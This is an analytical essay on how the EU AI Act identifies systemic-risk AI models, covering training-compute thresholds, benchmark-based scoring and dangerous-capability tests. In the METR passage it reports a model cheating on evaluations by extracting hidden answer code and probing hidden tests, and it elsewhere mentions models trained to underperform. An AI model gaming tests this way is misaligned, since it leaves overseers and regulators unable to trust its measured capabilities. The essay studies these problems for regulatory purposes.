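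Under the guidelines, a provider's estimate determines whether it must notify the Commission. The provider does not have to add a safety margin, but it may not subtract 30% from a figure it believes to be correct. The Act's presumption, however, depends on the actual amount of computation. If a company estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and its logs later show 1.1 × 10^25, its model has been over the threshold since its training compute passed 10^25.

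Estimates for real models often differ more than Alder's. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggested that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), although an annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean. If Alder's hardware estimate for the main run had been 1.4 times its architecture estimate, the geometric mean would have been about 1.07 × 10^25, above the threshold before counting any reinforcement learning.

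A model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be noticeably more capable than one trained with 9.5 × 10^24. A tenfold difference in training compute is good evidence of a difference in capability, but the Act treats models on either side of 10^25 FLOP differently, however close they are.

### How many models are above it

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has the most detailed public count of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 it had found 33, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4. It believes another 22 are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out.

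Epoch grades nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so each model's true training compute could be below the threshold even if its estimate met the Commission's 30% standard.

When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch may infer a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the test models below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the two closest to it were both wrongly estimated to be above it. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24.

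Epoch's list differs from the set of systemic-risk models under the Act. It includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch made its estimate, and Epoch did not consider whether developers offer their models in the EU. Epoch left out versions built on a listed model, in line with its understanding of how the EU rules would work.

No later count of comparable detail is public. The copy of Epoch's list from 24 November 2026 still includes no model released after mid-2025. Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

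The public knows least about the training compute of the newest closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. In a summary from September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article available in May 2026, notes that figures for proprietary models are estimates. The flagship models of 2026 were probably trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but outsiders can't check this from published figures.

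### Better models from less compute

Critics had questioned the threshold before any of the duties applied. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. She also found no clear scientific justification for the EU's threshold of 10^25 or for the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) similarly argued to policymakers that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

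The relationship between training compute and capability has loosened mainly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, through better data, designs and training methods. Published estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. If a given level of ability took 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2024, two years later it would take about 1.1 × 10^24 at the lower rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the higher rate. The latter is below the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things, such as progress at the frontier and the computation needed to catch up with it.

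Erben and colleagues reply that companies have tended to use efficiency gains for larger training runs. The most advanced models would therefore still be among those trained with the most compute, even as older abilities came to require less. They recommend using the threshold to find the top 10 to 20 models and having the Commission designate smaller dangerous ones under Annex XIII. This approach fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. It works less well if an efficient developer matches the top models with a fraction of the compute, because the Commission must then find that model itself. No DeepSeek model is among Epoch's 33, although Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as leading examples of efficient training.

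GPT-5 is probably an exception to the claim that the best models use the most compute. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but it probably used less training compute. It could still have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and even a fifth of that is above the threshold. This mismatch between the two models' compute and capability would matter more if the threshold were higher.

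Training after the main run can also change a model greatly with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. However, results on one narrow test do not make a small model generally capable, and the researchers note that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones.

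### Reasoning at run time

A model can also improve its answers by doing more computation after a user asks a question. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. This computation does not count towards the threshold, because recital 111 covers only activities before deployment.

Erben and colleagues consider run-time computation outside the scope of a threshold for developers because they expect companies further down the value chain to use it. That is reasonable if a customer adds software that makes a model try a problem many times. It is less convincing for o1, because OpenAI trained the model to reason using run-time computation and sells it in that form.

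Compute used to train a model to reason counts toward the presumption of systemic risk. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on training after the main run, mostly to improve reasoning. They say they probably would not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier. The presumption therefore reflects some of the compute used to develop reasoning models, but it can't distinguish a model that answers at once from one that can usefully work on a problem for hours.

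Run-time reasoning also makes a model's training compute harder for outsiders to infer. Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because those scores partly reflect the computation the models do while answering.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that the smaller model acquires some of the larger one's abilities. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

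Suppose a company trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP. It then spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP using the parent to generate private training data and 3 × 10^24 FLOP training a student model on that data. The student's compute totals 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, even though its abilities depend on a training run ten times the threshold. The student could still qualify as posing systemic risk if it were as capable as the most advanced models, but the Commission would have no reason to suspect this from its compute.

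There are practical reasons for the exclusion. A company that distils someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took to train. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of the original model's training contributed to the distilled model's abilities.

Another passage in the guidelines may narrow the gap. The Commission treats further development by the same provider after a large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason for defining "model" broadly. On one reading, a student model that a company distills from its own systemic-risk model could count as the same model. But this reading is hard to reconcile with counting the student's compute separately, and the guidelines do not explain how the two passages fit together.

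Merging models raises the opposite problem, because a company that combines the weights of several models must add up the compute used to train them, even though the result may be little better than the best of them. Erben and colleagues warn that accounting rules can steer developers towards some techniques and away from others. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, raises a similar concern about compute thresholds favouring particular technologies and business models. A company that modifies another provider's model has a separate threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute.

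### Checking a provider's figure

The Commission depends heavily on providers to report their own compute. It can demand the documentation behind an estimate, including the parameter count, training time and energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates agree. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of misreporting. Alder could leave out its reinforcement learning compute and declare 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP without creating a suspicious gap. A company willing to falsify its records could also make the two estimates agree.

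An outsider who knew only that Alder had used 10,000 of these chips for 30 days could not tell whether training had exceeded the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The chips would have performed 5.2 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and 1.6 × 10^25 at 60%.

Cloud companies have independent records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. But a developer can split its training between several cloud companies or use its own data centres. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary disclosure. The US executive order of 2023 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

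Regulators could also map large clusters of chips from company announcements, energy use or satellite images. This might reveal who could train a large model, but not what they trained. Chips that securely record their own workloads would provide better evidence, but Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available. Until it is, the Commission's best source may be an employee who reveals that a company's figures are false, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to such reports.

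Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This approach can't distinguish a false declaration from a gain in efficiency, but both are worth investigating, since an unusually efficient model may be a candidate for designation.

### Raising, keeping or replacing the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre says their work informed the Commission's guidelines. Changing the threshold, however, would require a delegated act.

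A higher threshold would better match the idea of the "most advanced" models. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the Act's 10^25 threshold for the presumption. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a model just above 10^25 will probably be further behind the frontier each year. But a threshold of 10^26 would soon have the same problem. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

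It is also hard to know which models a higher threshold would exclude. Of Epoch's 33 models, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch gives no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which the Code's drafters counted among the most advanced models, so nobody could have told from public information whether a threshold of 10^26 would have covered them.

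Erben and colleagues also discuss tying the threshold to the frontier, such as by setting it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what they recommend elsewhere in the study. Such a rule would adjust automatically only if developers disclosed their largest runs, so a company could influence its own and its rivals' duties by choosing what to publish.

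Another option is to keep the 10^25 threshold but use it only to decide which models need a closer look, as Heim and Koessler defended. Under the current Act, crossing the threshold triggers the safety duties immediately. The European Commission has raised the possibility of additional thresholds. One could be a capability test for models above 10^25, although the Commission would need a test it trusted.

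Keeping the compute threshold low as a first filter seems better than raising it, if the Commission can make the second stage quick. False alarms would then do little harm, while a higher threshold would give the Commission less warning about efficient models. But training compute below 10^25 floating-point operations is weak evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, because of how fast efficiency improves and how distillation is counted.

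The Commission could also replace compute as the main indicator. A threshold based on training cost would be easier for the public to understand, but it would need adjusting as computation becomes cheaper, and officials would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in a cost threshold. Benchmark scores are a more serious alternative because they measure what a model can do, but they are available only after training, depend on how the tester prompts the model, and can be misleading if a developer has trained the model to underperform.

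## General capability benchmarks as evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike training compute, which measures an input to training, a benchmark score measures how well the model did on those tasks.

The Act doesn't list tests or set a passing score, and it defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of existing models. To use benchmark scores, the Commission would therefore have to choose the tests, combine the results and decide which existing model to use as the threshold. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the JRC, works through these steps but leaves open whether its method would count as a suitable tool under Article 51.

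### Turning several scores into one

Hobbhahn and colleagues begin with a set of benchmarks. They want ones that developers already use widely and that either measure general abilities or cover a skill the others miss. Each benchmark should be public and require no more than roughly $1,000 and three days' work by one skilled employee. They would drop a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

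Their full basket has six benchmarks, but their worked example uses only four.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions with ten options, from many academic subjects | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

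The weights come from principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. If each model's scores on two benchmarks were plotted as a point on a chart, the points would form a long, thin cloud, with weak models at one end and strong ones at the other. The analysis finds the line along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. A model's position on that line is its overall score. The calculation works the same way with four benchmarks.

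Scores on some tests vary more than on others, so the researchers first put all the tests on a common scale. The overall score is then:

score = sum over benchmarks of p × (x − m) / s

Here x is the model's result on a benchmark, m is the average result of all models, s is the spread of their results, and p is how much that benchmark contributes to the line. Because m, s and p stay fixed after the first calculation, the formula reduces to a weighted sum. To score a model in the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, an evaluator writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight in the table, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

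GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because models' scores on it are closer together. On the common scale, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26%, so the result is close to a simple average. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the authority averages the scores or sets the weights itself. They think this would lose very little accuracy.

The last step is to pick a reference model, whose score becomes the threshold. Suppose the Commission picks one with the results below and compares it with a fictional candidate.

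| Benchmark | Reference model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70% | 78% |
| GPQA-diamond | 50% | 60% |
| MATH level 5 | 60% | 50% |
| HumanEval | 90% | 85% |
| Overall score | 1.37 | 1.57 |

The candidate passes, although it is worse at both mathematics and programming. Whether this is the right result under the Act is unclear, because the definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't specify whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The result is also sensitive to a single benchmark score. If the candidate had scored 53% on GPQA-diamond instead of 60%, its overall score would be 1.34 and it would fail.

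To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages and drop low scorers along the way. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is eliminated at the first stage. The next stage requires at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents, using tools over many steps to fix software or build machine-learning programs.

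### The trial on 33 models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the formula on 33 models, from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. A single number therefore captures most of the variation between these models on these four tests, but loses almost a third of it.

The reference model was GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, and its score of 0.99 served as the benchmark threshold. Nine models reached it. The results conflict with the compute presumption in both directions. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, scored only 0.52 and would fall below the benchmark threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the Act's compute threshold, but scored 1.11 and would pass. Some disagreement is desirable in a second kind of evidence, because a benchmark test that always gave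 the same result as the compute figure would add no information.

The trial was presented as a proof of concept and is too rough to show which of the two is right about any particular model. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st of the 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. With 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, it would have failed at the first stage. The table also lists the smallest Llama 2 model at 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. The MATH figure is almost certainly an error. A few gaps in the table were filled with statistical estimates, but these entries are not identified.

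Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested how stable the ranking was when the data changed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Removing one benchmark gave values from 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave values from 0.80 to 0.88. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points gave 0.91. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

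This is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but less so about a legal threshold. A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models change order. Most of these pairs are likely to be models close together in the ranking, and a provider contesting its classification is likely to have a model close to the threshold. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, scored 0.94 in the trial and would have passed GPT-4o with less than two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

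### Choosing the reference model

The formula can rank models, but it cannot determine the cutoff for the "most advanced" ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they chose GPT-4o as the cutoff arbitrarily and that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If they had used o1-preview, only two of the 33 models would have reached the cutoff instead of nine.

The researchers suggest placing the threshold between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it. To do this, the regulator must already know which models belong to the group. A natural gap in the scores would help, but there was none around GPT-4o in the trial. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the choice to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk. A provider that lost a case because of the reference model would therefore have little to object to in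 the statistics and would have to argue that the Commission's policy choice was unreasonable.

### Is the model general-purpose at all?

A model can be in the systemic-risk category only if it is general-purpose, which the Commission judges roughly by training compute. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, looked for a test based on abilities instead, also for the JRC. They started from 14 cognitive abilities that earlier researchers had derived partly from theories of human intelligence, and kept four broad domains:

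- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a body of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues reject averaging accuracy across benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. They recommend Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method in which a language model follows a written guide to rate how much of each ability each question demands. For example, a question might need little searching but a lot of logic. The ADeLe collection contains more than 16,000 questions rated this way.

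A model then answers the questions, and its level in a domain is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If it answers 80% of level 3 questions correctly, 50% of level 4 and 20% of level 5, its level is 4. For each domain, the evaluators leave out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured, so that a model doesn't fail a search question because of the mathematics in it.

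The researchers would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. Measuring level 5 directly would require testing about 100,000 people, so they propose to estimate the upper levels from results on easier questions and from experts. This makes the scale least certain at the top, where the strongest models are.

The last step combines the domains into one generality score. A model that reaches level 5 in three domains and level 2 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 4.25, a geometric mean of 3.98 and a harmonic mean of 3.64. With a threshold of 4, it would pass only on the arithmetic mean, which lets strong domains make up for weak ones. The choice of mean made little difference for the 15 models that Burden and colleagues examined, because most of them had fairly even abilities, but the choice of threshold made much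 more difference.

| Model | Generality score (arithmetic mean) | Passes at 3.0 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

Burden and colleagues do not recommend a fixed threshold, but they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations and would include GPT-4o. In their own figures, GPT-4o scores just below 4.0. The same threshold would include a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and it would exclude Llama 3.1 405B. This suggests that the score is sensitive to training in step-by-step reasoning, which isn't the same as generality. Even the lower threshold would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind the first ChatGPT, although legislators added rules for general-purpose models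 largely because of ChatGPT.

The method of grading questions may be more useful than these thresholds. Given one new question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, predictions based on ADeLe levels ranked the two in the right order at least 85% of the time. The scale can also be kept when benchmarks change, because a level describes what a question demands, whichever test it comes from. The formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues has no common scale, so replacing a benchmark means calculating new weights and a new threshold.

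The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite that Epoch AI keeps up to date, handles changing tests differently, using a statistical model similar to those used in school examinations. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and the further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. Two models can therefore receive comparable ratings even if they weren't tested on all the same benchmarks, as long as enough other results link them. This would suit a regulator who has to follow many models from published scores. But those scores come from different testers using different methods, and the regulator would still have to decide which rating counts as "most advanced".

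### When the best models run out of questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra and described the benchmark as saturated.

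A cut-off at 30% would have separated a frontier model from the rest for only a few months. The saturation rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would react slowly, since it needs three models within a percentage point of the maximum. This test is so small that one problem is worth more than two percentage points, so three models would need perfect scores before the rule applied. The test would have stopped being useful for comparing them some time before that.

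The problems also changed between those results. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the old version. These changes could therefore explain some of the rise to 98%, but better models must explain most of it.

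Epoch AI had already changed the scores of several models in January 2026 after finding similar mistakes in two problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Chance also affects which problems a model solves. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. The legal definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, so a provider could reasonably ask which version of the test the Commission used and how many attempts the model had.

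A new test can be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had resolved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, or 3%, though it scored 98% on another difficult mathematics test. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is among the most advanced.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

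Faulty questions are harder to notice than saturation, which is visible from the scores. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, is one of the six benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed in October 2025. Four months later, its creator advised developers to stop using it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a function's name, and rejected programs that worked. Others checked for extra features that the description did not include.

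The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for its model. But the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement lay in problems that a model could hardly solve without access to the answer.

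Some models seem to have seen the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions from memory. The benchmark consists of public software, which developers also use to train models. Such contamination raises a model's score without making the model more capable. OpenAI says that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but it does not estimate how many points this added. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how coding tests rank its models, though outsiders can check OpenAI's examples because the benchmark is public.

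A test that rejects good answers could keep an advanced model below the threshold, while contamination could lift an ordinary one above it. The regulator can't assume that these errors cancel out. If two models score near the threshold, their ranking might depend on how much of the test each developer happened to include in its training data.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but frontier models' scores on it also climbed quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. A regulator that had followed OpenAI's advice would have had to change its coding test twice.

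### The same model with different software

A harness is the software that presents a test's tasks to a model, passes on the model's actions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, shows how much the harness can affect scores. Its scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

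| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already found that these features mattered for an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both features enabled.

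ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface. OpenAI replies that this harness underestimates its models, because they learn to work with their reasoning preserved and customers use them this way. Both approaches are reasonable. Using the standard harness allows models to be compared under equal conditions, while adapting the harness to each model shows what it can do under conditions that suit it.

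For classification, the second question seems closer to the law. Any customer can switch on these features, so anyone who might misuse the resulting capability has access to it. But the Commission would then have to give the reference model the same advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's preferred set-up, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. A regulator that copied both figures from published tables would greatly exaggerate the gap.

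The problem is worse in a rebuttal, where the provider supplies the evidence. A company in OpenAI's position could truthfully report either 17.5% or 99.9% for Astra, depending on whether it wanted the model to look weak or strong. Burden and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix the tools and other software in advance, use the same ones for every model and explain what each contributes. That would make the choice of software visible, but it would still be a judgment call.

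### Three answers from one set of results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is meant to be easier to interpret than a percentage score. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The scale has no maximum, which avoids one form of saturation, but METR still needs tasks long enough to test the best models.

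In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
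| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. If the Commission had set a threshold of 24 hours, the model would have met it under the second and third rules but not the first. Even under the first rule, the confidence interval includes 24 hours.

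Counting attempts that involve cheating as failures seems right if the aim is to measure whether a model can do the assigned work. But it could underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Finding the loophole may also take skill, especially in computer security. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a provider's test design could change the result without anyone misreporting a score.

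METR judged overall that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. This is a sensible way to handle a failed test, but if the Commission did the same, it would be relying on expert opinion instead of a measurement, and the provider could contest that opinion with its own experts.

### Rotating tests, fixed protocols and relative bars

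Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated several of these problems. They propose updating the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months, and suggest that the authority could keep some questions hidden. Hidden questions make contamination less likely, but they also prevent providers from testing their own models, which was the reason for wanting public benchmarks. The authority could sensibly use public tests for a first check and hidden ones for close cases.

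Test problems have to be kept secret from model developers too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4 set. Epoch AI found no sign that this access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. With so few problems, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. A provider could still fairly complain if a rival with privileged access to the test outscored it.

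The legal process may be too slow for updates every six months. If the Commission wrote the basket and the bar into a delegated act, the period for objections alone could last six months. The Commission could instead put the method in the act and leave the list of tests to guidelines, but a provider might then argue that guidelines cannot decide who has legal duties.

The main remedy for differences between testers is a fixed protocol. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify that a model should reason before answering, be given no worked examples, and be run three times on most question sets. If the authority gets a substantially better score with the same method, its result replaces the provider's. They also expect companies to be reluctant to publish low scores, because customers would notice. This deterrent is weaker for hidden tests, whose results customers may never see. A fixed protocol can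 also handicap a new kind of model, as the token limit did to DeepSeek-R1, so it needs an exception for models that the set-up clearly doesn't suit.

Setting the threshold relative to a reference model solves the problem of a fixed score going out of date. The Commission would test the reference model and the candidate together, on the same questions and with equally careful preparation, so a faulty question would usually lower both scores. The comparison does not correct for contamination if only one developer trained on the answers, or help if both models score close to 100%. The Commission would also need continued access to the reference model, which its developer may have withdrawn from sale.

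None of this removes random error, so the Commission should treat a narrow difference as undecided. A candidate that beats the reference on several unrelated tests, under more than one harness, is very likely to be as capable. The fictional candidate with 1.57 against 1.37 doesn't meet that standard, and the choice of tests could decide its case. However, the Act has no undecided category, so a model with an unclear result stays classified if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, and below that figure it stays unclassified unless the Commission finds other evidence.

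Scores can also change after the decision. According to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. OpenAI published its improved ARC-AGI-3 result for GPT-5.6 Sol about a month after METR's evaluation, without retraining the model. If such a model had been below the compute threshold, a low score from June would have been a poor reason not to classify it as posing systemic risk in August.

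## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers, governments and academics run separate tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, because a high score on a chemistry test does not show that a model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon.

A model can be well behind the frontier in general ability and still be dangerous. In the safety test summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as less capable than its most advanced models, but it still treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In one part of a test on RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both stronger overall, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

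### A capability threshold plus safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the JRC's external studies, considers how such tests could help to classify models. Vanschoren also co-wrote the proposal for combining general benchmarks into one score. The study is based on the third draft of the Code of Practice, but the four risks it covers are the same as in the final version.

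Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" for classification that combines a threshold for general capability with a bad result on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour or potential for misuse in a particular area. He does not specify whether a model must meet both conditions or only one.

If a model had to meet both conditions, a frontier model that did well on the safety benchmarks would stay out of the category. This conflicts with the plain reading of Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are enough. If either condition sufficed, weaker models with a dangerous specialism could be included because of their safety benchmark results. This seems closer to Vanschoren's aim of finding models that are risky whatever their general intelligence. The Commission would have to designate such models under Annex XIII and explain how their risk could be "specific to" high-impact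 capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires.

Thorough safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations. A model that scored below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no more testing. Models above the threshold, and models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo detailed tests for risks such as CBRN weapons and cyber offence.

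Anthropic already does something similar. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks because the model was not at the frontier. For stronger models, it also uses human experts and participants.

This plan's weakness is that the first tier has to catch the exceptions. Vanschoren says that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, yet he would use quick versions of them to screen every model. For weapons and cyber offence, the first tier would rely only on general scores and the model's intended use. It could miss a small model that is unusually good at virology unless the developer marketed it for that purpose.

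### Ability and willingness

Some safety benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, while others measure its tendency to behave harmfully. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of hazard and scores how well a model resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do well on a test that measures refusals, even if it has all the relevant knowledge. The Commission disregards this kind of training when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, so a good score should not help a provider rebut the presumption. A bad score is also hard to interpret, because a model can agree to a dangerous request and then give a useless answer.

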